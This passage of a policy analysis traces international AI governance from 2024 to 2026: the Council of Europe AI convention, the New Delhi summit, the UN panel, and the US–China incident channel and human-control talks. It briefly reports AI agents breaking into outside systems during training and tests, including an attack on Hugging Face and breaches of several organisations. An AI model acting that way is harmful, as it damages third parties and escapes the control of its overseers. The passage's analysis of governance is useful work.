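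The main duties concern people's rights when they encounter AI. Each party to the convention must:

- make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law;
- prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the independence of judges;
- give people a legal remedy if AI systems violate their rights;
- see that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and that users can identify content made by AI.

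These are legal duties, which no summit text contains. But the negotiators avoided most of the hard questions. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. National defence is outside the convention. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security clause a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies whatever type of organisation does the work, so it could cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence agency.

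The convention is also loose on private companies. Under Article 3, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. A government can either apply the full duties to these companies or take other measures it considers suitable.

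According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway has chosen to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen to take "other appropriate measures". Almost all the leading models come from private companies, so this choice decides whether the convention affects frontier AI. Even the stricter option concerns rights, not dangerous capabilities.

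The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) states that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. Negotiators disagreed about much of the text in earlier drafts. In December 2023 a draft still had brackets, which usually mark disputed wording, around a sentence expressing concern that AI may undermine human dignity. An earlier version also allowed for later agreements, binding or not, on particular sectors, which made the framework a way to settle the principles first and postpone the detail.

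Critics thought governments had conceded too much. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the principles "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubted anyone could enforce them. The defence is that a narrower or stricter text would have had fewer signatories. The United States and Britain both signed on the first day, and it is hard to imagine either accepting international supervision of its intelligence services.

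This compromise would have made any of the researchers' drafts unworkable. A limit on training large models would have to cover private companies, which build nearly all of them, and could hardly exempt national security, the reason a government would most want to exceed the limit. The 57 countries and the EU that negotiated the convention avoided both issues. China did not sign the convention.

The Council of Europe's convention had 21 signatories as of June 2026, when Albania joined (Council of Europe, 2026). Fifteen are Council of Europe members, and the others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the day the Paris summit closed. France, Germany and the other EU countries are not listed individually because the EU signed.

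Far fewer parties have ratified the convention than signed it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 and was still the only party to have done so in late October. Because the EU is not a member of the Council, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian business press article, draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's work to explain the delay. Ratification may need a vote in parliament, a legal review and new domestic laws. Governments may also hesitate because entry into force would start a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting that would interpret the convention and monitor how members applied it. The conference could not impose sanctions, but it could gradually turn broad principles into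 specific expectations. In the meantime, a signatory gets credit for supporting the treaty while giving up little.

Portfolio also points out that signing has legal effect. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's purpose, even before it ratifies. Still, two years after the ceremony in Vilnius, only the EU has gone beyond signing. It had the least to change, because it had passed its AI Act before it signed, and it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through that act.

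## New Delhi, Geneva and the US–China talks of 2026

Concern about advanced AI rose again in 2026, which helps test whether governments had dropped a sound plan only because it lacked support or had never had a plan. If they had a sound plan, they should have returned to it once they were worried enough; otherwise, they should have started again almost from the beginning. The test is imperfect, since worried governments could still have refused any limits, but the proposals they chose to discuss give some idea of what options they thought they had.

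### The New Delhi summit

India held the AI Impact Summit over five days in February 2026. Its main text, the New Delhi Declaration, appeared a day late with the support of 86 countries and two international organisations. The United States and China both endorsed it, as Nolan reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

The signatories called for wider access to AI, more use of it in health care and education, and ethical safeguards. Their main contribution to safety was a "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary shared collection of testing tools and good practice. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates had discussed national security risks and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not include these subjects. Less than two years earlier, in Seoul, ministers had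 defined both loss of control and help with biological weapons as severe risks.

It is not obvious why the United States signed the declaration. Nolan describes the text as built around inclusive, human-centred AI, language that Washington had reportedly objected to in Paris, and Kratsios used the summit to reject global governance of AI. But the declaration was voluntary, and during the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure the supply of computer chips and counter Chinese AI. A government that wanted India's cooperation on chips had little reason to embarrass its hosts by refusing to sign a text without obligations.

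AI companies also made voluntary commitments, as they had in Seoul. The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which leading developers and several Indian companies endorsed. These have little else in common with the Seoul commitments.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies promised | To publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks | To publish anonymous statistics on how people use their models, and to test models better in under-represented languages and cultures |
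| Purpose | Preventing severe harm | Understanding AI's effect on jobs and the economy; making models more reliable outside English |
| Deadline | The Paris summit | None reported |
| Most drastic step | Not developing or deploying a model whose risks a company cannot reduce enough | None |

The promise on languages has some value for safety, because a safeguard that works only in English is easy to get round. The government testing institutes found in 2024 that a leading model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. But the New Delhi commitments did not require the Seoul signatories that still lacked a safety framework to produce one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all", and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

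Many delegates worried instead about depending on the United States and China, which control roughly 90% of the world's computing infrastructure for AI. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, argued that every government and hospital needed its own access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". He was worried that a foreign supplier might cut off a service, whereas the researchers who had proposed a pause button wanted governments to be able to stop dangerous training. A country that fears being cut off will want more AI of its own, so it may well see limits on development as a way to keep it dependent.

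### The United Nations panel and dialogue

Of the proposals from 2024, governments did most to carry out those for a scientific panel and a regular dialogue at the United Nations. They promised both in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in September 2024, while Biden was president. The Assembly settled the details in a resolution in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and write an annual summary of the evidence. Like the International AI Safety Report, the summary must not tell governments what policy to adopt. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance would meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI.

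The Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, the same month as the New Delhi summit. China and many American allies were among the 117 countries that voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members did not vote. The American delegate objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

This is one of the clearest cases of a government withdrawing support. The United States had joined the consensus for a panel and a dialogue, and the Assembly gave both a task and a timetable, but Washington then voted against appointing the panel's members. The plan involved only studying and discussing AI, however, and the American vote did not stop it. This suggests that other governments can go ahead without Washington when they need nothing from American companies.

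The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside AI for Good, a large UN technology conference. The Dialogue's two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion, so governments don't have to agree on a text. This makes it easier for governments to attend, but it also means the Dialogue cannot produce a rule by itself. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI, which excludes the danger that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack, a subject the US and China chose to discuss with each other that autumn.

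### Why concern returned

Most of the new concern came from AI agents that broke into outside systems while companies were training or testing them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in a June exercise an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Axios and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to slow down.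 By 14 September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

### The talks under Biden

American and Chinese officials had discussed AI before. Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, and agreed to hold talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office.

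The main result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. This was easy to accept because neither government was proposing to let a machine make that decision. Outsiders also cannot check whether either government follows the principle. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called it an important point of agreement, but noted signs that both countries were bringing AI deeper into their nuclear and related systems.

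At the same meeting, Biden raised deep concerns about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Two years later, this existing mistrust would make it harder to believe any warning that an AI system had broken into a network by accident.

### What the experts proposed

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, two members of a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese specialists published proposals for military AI. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened the dialogue since 2019, and its work informs official talks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai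 went further, as The Straits Times reported. He proposed:

- red lines that would stop AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons, or from attacking nuclear command systems on its own;
- protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and health care;
- a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same words for different degrees of autonomy;
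- a military hotline for incidents involving AI.

The proposals address the danger that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the country it hit might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered an attack. Both sides have a selfish reason to cooperate because either could be the victim. They have much less incentive to limit training, which each suspects would help the other. But neither government officially endorsed the proposals, and the red lines would be hard to verify, since no country is likely to let its rival inspect its nuclear command system.

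### The agreement of September 2026

The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September for talks mainly about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI talks in one sentence at the end. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which relies on a Reuters report, gives more detail. Officials proposed that the leaders consider a system of warnings about rogue AI anywhere in the world and about autonomous systems whose actions the other side might take for an attack.

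Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet listing the outcomes, which included a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents. Kelly and colleagues were arguably still right, because each government announced the deal in its own words.

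*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the first part the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese version, in *Urgent* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua, referred only to "artificial intelligence". The difference in names matters little by itself, but it shows that the two sides had not agreed on a common text even for the title. Both governments said the next round would take place by or in November.

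Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what either side would tell the other. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times reported.

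Testing before release was the most promising item, since ministers in Seoul had favoured outside testing and the government institutes had spent two years learning how to do it. China had no part in the institutes' network, so even a modest exchange would have been new. The American side listed pre-release testing among the expected topics, but China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention it, according to EconoTimes. It is also unclear how much the Americans meant to share, given that the White House had asked developers that autumn to keep new models from British testers.

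Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions of the agreement, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and the other that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

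The first of these rules covers every decision, down to a drone choosing a target, while the second would let a general order an operation and leave the rest to machines. Neither defines "involved", so a person who approved a computer's recommendation in two seconds might count as involved. Jiang had proposed a shared definition to prevent this ambiguity. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice.

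VOA reported that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the closest Chinese version, a Xinhua account in which Xi asked Trump for joint efforts against the security risks of AI and to keep the technology "under human control". Xi may have meant the same thing as Bessent, but Xinhua's wording does not mention military decisions and could refer to any kind of AI.

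On 20 November Trump added that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details about their content or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was still a marked change from September. On 19 November he had told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist" regulation. The two positions are compatible if he objects to international bodies but will accept a deal with China alone.

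| Date | Result | Form |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Officials exchange views | No joint statement |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | A principle that both presidents endorsed |
| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue and an incident channel | Separate announcements by each government |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's account on television |
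| November 2026, after Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters |

Governments' promises have covered more subjects since 2024 but have not become firmer. None limits what a company may build or revives the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul.

### What each side refused

The United States refused to relax its controls on advanced chips. The Commerce Department closed the rental loophole on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, remained the most advanced one that China could buy under licence. He also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. A government that holds this view will not agree to a slowdown unless it is sure that China is slowing down too.

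China was wary of slowing down. Tom's Hardware reports that unidentified Chinese officials or commentators suggested that American companies' calls for a slower pace could be used to hamper Chinese developers. This suspicion is reasonable. If Chinese companies are several months behind, a joint pause would keep them there, and American export controls would make it harder to catch up afterwards.

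An agreement that both sides found fair would therefore probably have to cover chips as well as safety. Washington might, for example, relax some controls in return for inspections, much as Belfield's proposed agency would reward compliance with access to chips. There is no public sign that either government has offered such a trade, and it would be difficult to negotiate because Washington treats the controls as a matter of national security and Beijing treats them as an attempt to hold it back. The incident channel was attractive because it let both governments avoid the issue of chip controls.

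### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel lets one government quickly warn another that something has gone wrong. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they added rules on when to use such links, each promising to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The hotline had existed for eight years without those rules, so a channel can be worth having before its details are complete, although whether anyone uses it in time depends on those details.

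| What the channel needs | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A definition of an incident that requires a warning | None made public |
| A government that finds out quickly | Depends largely on what companies notice and report |
| Staff who can send and receive messages at any hour | Neither government has said who they are |
| An agreed response to a warning | None made public |
| A reason to believe the message | Untested |

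Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when to warn each other of an AI incident, as EconoTimes reported. If the threshold is too low, warnings about minor break-ins will bury the serious ones, but if it is too high, officials may wait until the damage is done. One workable rule would be to warn whenever an AI system has entered a network in the other country without permission, whether or not it caused harm. This rule is simple, but it would require governments to admit to events they might prefer to keep quiet.

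Governments usually own the weapons involved in nuclear accidents, but private companies own the most advanced AI models. A government can therefore warn its rival of an AI incident only if the company reports it first. No federal law in the United States requires developers to report such incidents. The administration's Super Intelligence Force told companies in the autumn to report them, but the White House accord is voluntary. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but the reports go to a state emergency office. Companies also normally have 15 days to file, which is far too slow for a warning meant to prevent another country from retaliating. Chinese rules in force since late 2025 give network operators only hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents, so Beijing may be better informed about its companies than Washington is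 about American ones.

A duty to report would not be enough either. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, the American government could not have sent a useful warning for a week, because OpenAI had not yet linked the attack to its agents. The channel therefore also depends on how closely companies monitor their agents, which the accord covers only through voluntary promises.

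Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated the channel alongside trade. Neither runs the agencies that would detect or respond to a cyberattack, so other officials will need to operate it. KJZZ reported that Trump replaced the White House's cyber director in November amid a growing number of technology outages. That change may slow the American side's work on the channel.

The Chinese and US armed forces offer a more developed model for the AI channel. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes two series of regular meetings. In one, naval and air officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November to review how both sides had applied their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and they chose the topics for 2027. In the other, a group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The AI channel would benefit from a similar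 routine, in which officials who know each other review past incidents and agree on what should have happened.

Even an established channel can fail in a diplomatic crisis, when a warning about AI would be most valuable. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined.

If Washington learned that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese power company's network, and told Beijing that it was an accident, Beijing would have to decide whether the message was true or a cover for spying. Washington could send technical records to prove it, but these might reveal how the model works or which weakness it found. Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that the two countries could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder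 even that. Honest reports about minor incidents would give each side some record by which to judge the other when a serious one occurred.

Both powers have accepted the channel, so it does reasonably well on the test that the treaty drafts failed. It specifies an action but not when a government must take it, and it has no published start date. It is meant to limit the damage from an incident, while the work on thresholds in Seoul was meant to stop dangerous models from reaching that point. In 2026 governments were therefore building something new and smaller, which fits the second explanation better than the first.

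### The Geneva summit of June 2027

The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government set out its broad plans on 12 August 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). That was after the Hugging Face attack but before the companies' calls for a slowdown, the White House accord and the agreement between Trump and Xi. The timing matters because France fixed its summit's themes well before the final negotiations, when it was hard to bring safety back.

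Governments will have more to build on in Geneva than they had in Paris, because the companies that signed the White House accord should have auditors and minimum standards in place by then. Other governments could ask their own developers to match those standards, or ask the network of testing institutes to compare them. They could also set a new deadline for the Seoul thresholds and this time make an official responsible for the draft. This would be easier if Washington and Beijing arrived with an agreement of their own, though the two governments might equally decide they no longer need a summit.

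Pressure to act has continued since Shenzhen. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Global Times, Trump and Xi have also agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries. They are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their first chance to put the "joint guardrails" in writing.

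## Competing explanations of the retreat

The language of the summits clearly changed between 2023 and 2026, but commentators disagree about when the change began, what caused it and whether it did harm. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, describes a gradual shift that started in Seoul and ended in New Delhi, where she found neither "risk" nor "safety" in the declaration. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Paris belongs with Bletchley and Seoul, and the break came only in New Delhi. The British government's public account has no break. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, counts Paris among three successful "landmark" summits, although his government had refused to sign the Paris statement.

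The order of events is the best check on these accounts, because a cause has to come before its effect.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | The French AI company Mistral raises €105 million |
| November 2023 | France endorses the Bletchley Declaration |
| Late 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding EU rules for general-purpose models |
| March 2024 | France's AI commission publishes its report |
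| May 2024 | Ministers in Seoul promise work on thresholds; France is already using the name "AI Action Summit" |
| 5 November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the presidential election |
| 26 November 2024 | France lists its planned results, with no mention of thresholds or loss of control |
| 20–21 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order on AI and announces the Stargate investment project |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia loses $600 billion in market value after DeepSeek's new model alarms investors |
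| 30 January 2025 | A draft of the Paris statement leaks, with no warning of severe harm |
| 11 February 2025 | The summit closes, and the United States and Britain do not sign |

### The American election

Many accounts begin with Trump's return to office. Torchio (2025) wrote in *The Paris Summit* that international agreement on AI was cracking under "the pressures of Trumpian politics". Alanoca and Okolo (2026) wrote in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that the turbulence of Trump's first hundred days defined the Paris summit.

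Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, explains how Trump's election could affect so many other governments. The United States has unusual influence in talks on AI because its companies lead the field. Under Biden, it used that influence to promote cooperation. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers drew heavily on promises that companies had made to the White House, and the United States introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which 193 countries supported. Trump's officials instead put pressure on foreign governments over regulation. Days after his inauguration, Trump called European fines on Apple, Google and Meta "a form of taxation". Allies who were already arguing with him about tariffs and defence had good reason to avoid a dispute over AI as well.

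The G7 leaders' statement on AI in June 2025 fits this account, since it did not contain the word "safety". Shortly before the Paris summit, the think tank interface wrote that the EU seemed wary of provoking the tariffs Trump had threatened, and that the summit's agenda reflected this caution.

But the timing suggests that the election is not the full explanation, as Kraus acknowledges. France had chosen its themes and begun to question the EU's proposed liability law well before the vote. The election could plausibly explain why nobody revived the Seoul promise after France had neglected it, because a second Democratic administration would have had the influence to insist on a session about thresholds. Yet Biden's officials had more than five months between Seoul and the election, and no American draft from that period has come to light.

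### The French host

The best-timed evidence that France contributed to the retreat comes from Pouget (2024), *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*. He reported in July, more than three months before the US presidential election, that France had already made the risks of frontier AI a lower priority.

Pouget also explained why. France's AI commission, whose co-chair Anne Bouverot later organised the summit, largely dismissed the severe risks as hype and suspected that they served to justify rules that would shut newcomers out of a market American companies already dominated. It cited Biden's plan to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models, which it saw as a way to slow down foreign developers and make economic espionage easier. President Macron had long wanted Europe to follow a path separate from both the United States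 and China. Openly released AI models suited that aim, as well as the interests of Mistral, then worth $2 billion.

France had reversed its position on regulation by the end of 2023. Kraus notes that it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models about 18 months before it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. Mistral was founded in between. Its co-founder Cédric O, formerly Macron's digital minister, warned in 2023 that the costs of complying with the act could "kill Mistral". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* cites these links as a sign of how national self-interest derailed the summit. The evidence that lobbying caused the reversal is circumstantial, though, since a government that wanted its own AI industry might have chosen light rules without being lobbied.

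Some of the ideas that reached the French organisers treated openness as a form of safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) records a meeting of more than 45 specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. Their work on a research agenda for safety in open AI systems informed parts of the French programme. This approach is hard to combine with thresholds, however, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that anyone has been free to download.

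France alone was probably not responsible, because the change continued without it. Alanoca and Okolo describe the New Delhi summit as a continuation of the Paris one, moving from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions. The Seoul signatories could also have written down a threshold without France's agreement. Those who blame the host can reply that the summits depended on the host for everything, including the deadline. Velasco and colleagues found in a July 2026 update that the series still relied on host-driven agendas and an improvised secretariat. This dependence explains how France could let the promise lapse at Paris, but not why no other government took it up afterwards.

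### The investment race and DeepSeek

Mark Scott argued in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) that politicians had put short-term economic gain ahead of long-term fears. In a commentary for RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote that an international investment race began in early 2025, when the Bank of China followed the $500 billion Stargate project with a $137 billion plan. A government that expects more money from AI will be less willing to restrain its own companies before its rivals restrain theirs.

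DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made this problem worse in January 2025 by releasing a model that came close to the best American ones with fewer advanced chips. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) describes renewed doubts about whether American chip controls worked. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had heard many Europeans now thought they could compete too. He believed that DeepSeek had not fully caught up with the American companies and that everyone had panicked. In Paris, Macron promised simpler rules and said Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world".

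DeepSeek came too late to explain the French programme, which officials had settled by November. It may have influenced the mood at the summit, since MLex listed it among the main talking points. The wider race between companies started before Bletchley. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI within months of ChatGPT's release, and Google's managers had declared a "code red". Governments signed the Bletchley warning anyway, so the race alone cannot explain why they later dropped it.

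Defenders of the competition explanation can reply that the race grew more intense. By mid-2025 OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, and polls that Kraus cites showed people in France, Germany and the United States becoming more optimistic about AI products between 2022 and 2024, so governments had more to lose from restraint than in 2023. But competition also gives governments a reason to cooperate. If a Chinese company can nearly match the American leaders, a safety agreement among Western allies protects them less, so they have more reason to include China. Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks in 2026 while the race was still accelerating.

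### Weak foundations

A sceptic may doubt there was much to retreat from. *Who Can Break the AI Safety Deadlock?* (2026), a column about the New Delhi summit, describes the declaration as the kind of empty language that dozens of countries can endorse "without changing a thing". Even Mowshowitz, who mourned the process that began at Bletchley, called the Bletchley declaration "the usual diplomatic drek". *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts as "voluntary outcomes".

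According to this argument, a signature shows what a government wants only if signing requires it to give something up. Signing the Bletchley Declaration required no sacrifice, so it was not evidence of commitment, and leaving the declaration's warning out of the Paris statement was not evidence of a change of heart. France is the best example. Pouget observed that it had signed international declarations about grave threats from AI while playing those threats down. France may not have changed its mind between the two summits, but as host in Paris it had more control over the text.

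However, negotiators in Paris could have repeated the Bletchley warning as easily as governments had signed it. They copied polite references to the earlier summits, so somebody probably objected to the warning or thought it no longer worth including. France's signature in 2023 also suggests that it felt some pressure then to go along with the British and American view. If that pressure had gone by 2025, there had been a real change, even though no government had broken a rule.

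A second objection is that international cooperation often starts with weak texts. Ritchie and colleagues describe Bletchley as the beginning of an "iterative process of consensus-building". The European's *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* concedes that the declaration was short on detail but credits it with showing that the major powers saw AI as more than a commercial race. Campos and Touzet compare the summits with a 1955 conference in Geneva, where governments shared technical knowledge about civilian nuclear power during the Cold War. That conference helped to create a forum on nuclear governance, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Two years after Bletchley, the AI summits had produced nothing comparable. A sceptic can take the comparison as evidence that the foundations were weak, while an optimist can take it as evidence of what governments might have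 built if they had kept going.

### The view that Paris was a correction

Some commentators welcomed the change. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, praised the statement for moving away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats and towards sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, made the fullest case:

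1. In 2023, politicians were embarrassed to endorse fears of human extinction and afraid to dismiss them.
2. They therefore adopted the vague phrase "AI safety", which covered both those fears and the real dangers of advanced models.
3. The real dangers include novices making biological or chemical weapons, large-scale disinformation and new kinds of cyberattack.
4. Government institutes were already testing for these dangers. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly assessed OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.
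5. The summits could therefore stop discussing extinction and lose nothing useful.

MacCarthy thought Britain and the United States had missed an opportunity by not signing, because their signatures would have confirmed the change. An unsigned article on the website of eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes online trade in developing countries, called the Paris summit "not a step back but a leap forward". There is also a fairness argument. Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, so limits on those models may matter less to them than access to the technology and its effect on jobs.

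The trouble with MacCarthy's argument is that the Paris statement omitted the dangers he considers real, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, as well as those he considers speculative. He can reply that the testing institutes were the right place for work on such dangers, and the British institute did continue it. But without an agreed threshold for action, the institutes' results had little effect on companies, and a summit was the obvious place to agree on that threshold.

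Governments did not do much more about present harms either. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, found discussion of current harms "notably muted" in Paris. As the summit ended, the European Commission dropped its AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people harmed by AI win compensation. Alanoca and Okolo thought that societal impact, never central to the earlier summits, had been pushed aside entirely by 2026. Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the change of subject but still called Paris a missed opportunity, because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation.

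The claim that loss of control is far-fetched became harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Those who defend the retreat as a correction can fairly answer that the attack was a cybersecurity failure, which the institutes were already meant to study, and that it came nowhere near threatening humanity.

Ó hÉigeartaigh instead concluded from Paris that putting extreme risks, inclusion and economic growth into one text would weaken all three, and that safety and security needed their own narrower talks. He expected Washington to accept these more easily because they would not require broad regulation. The US–China agreement of 2026 on an incident channel supports his view so far, but it is too recent to show whether narrow talks lead to limits on companies.

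### The argument for lost support

The case that governments abandoned something workable depends mostly on the Seoul promise:

1. Ministers promised specific work in Seoul: proposals on risk thresholds, before the French summit.
2. Preparation had started. The OECD had consulted experts, a think tank had published interim thresholds, and an early draft of the Paris statement called for monitoring of the companies' promises.
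3. France, the host, left thresholds out of its main aims, and the United States, the most important power, turned against international rules.
4. Nothing had happened since Seoul to make thresholds less necessary. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 described evidence of growing risks.
5. The work therefore stopped because governments no longer supported it.

Transformer makes nearly this argument, writing that Seoul "secured commitments to develop concrete risk thresholds" and that Paris ignored them. The first claim overstates the Seoul outcome, because the ministers stated only an ambition. Belfield described it more carefully as an agreement to "work towards" a shared understanding.

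The second premise is the weakest, because none of the drafts that existed set out government thresholds. The think tank's paper had no official backing, the OECD asked experts about thresholds in general, and the Paris draft concerned promises companies had made. The fourth premise is stronger. It suggests that the ministers had as much reason to want thresholds in February 2025 as in May 2024, so the explanation has to lie in politics or in the difficulty of the task.

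A defender can also argue that a government can abandon a project it has barely started, such as a railway cancelled after the first surveys. The comparison works only if governments meant to write the thresholds. They had money and staff for testing models, but there is no sign that any of them assigned anyone to write thresholds.

### The argument that there was no agreed plan

The opposing case starts from the same promise:

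1. Governments can abandon an agreed plan only if they have one.
2. In Seoul, ministers expressed an ambition to develop proposals, which governments would then only have to consider.
3. No government text on thresholds has come to light.
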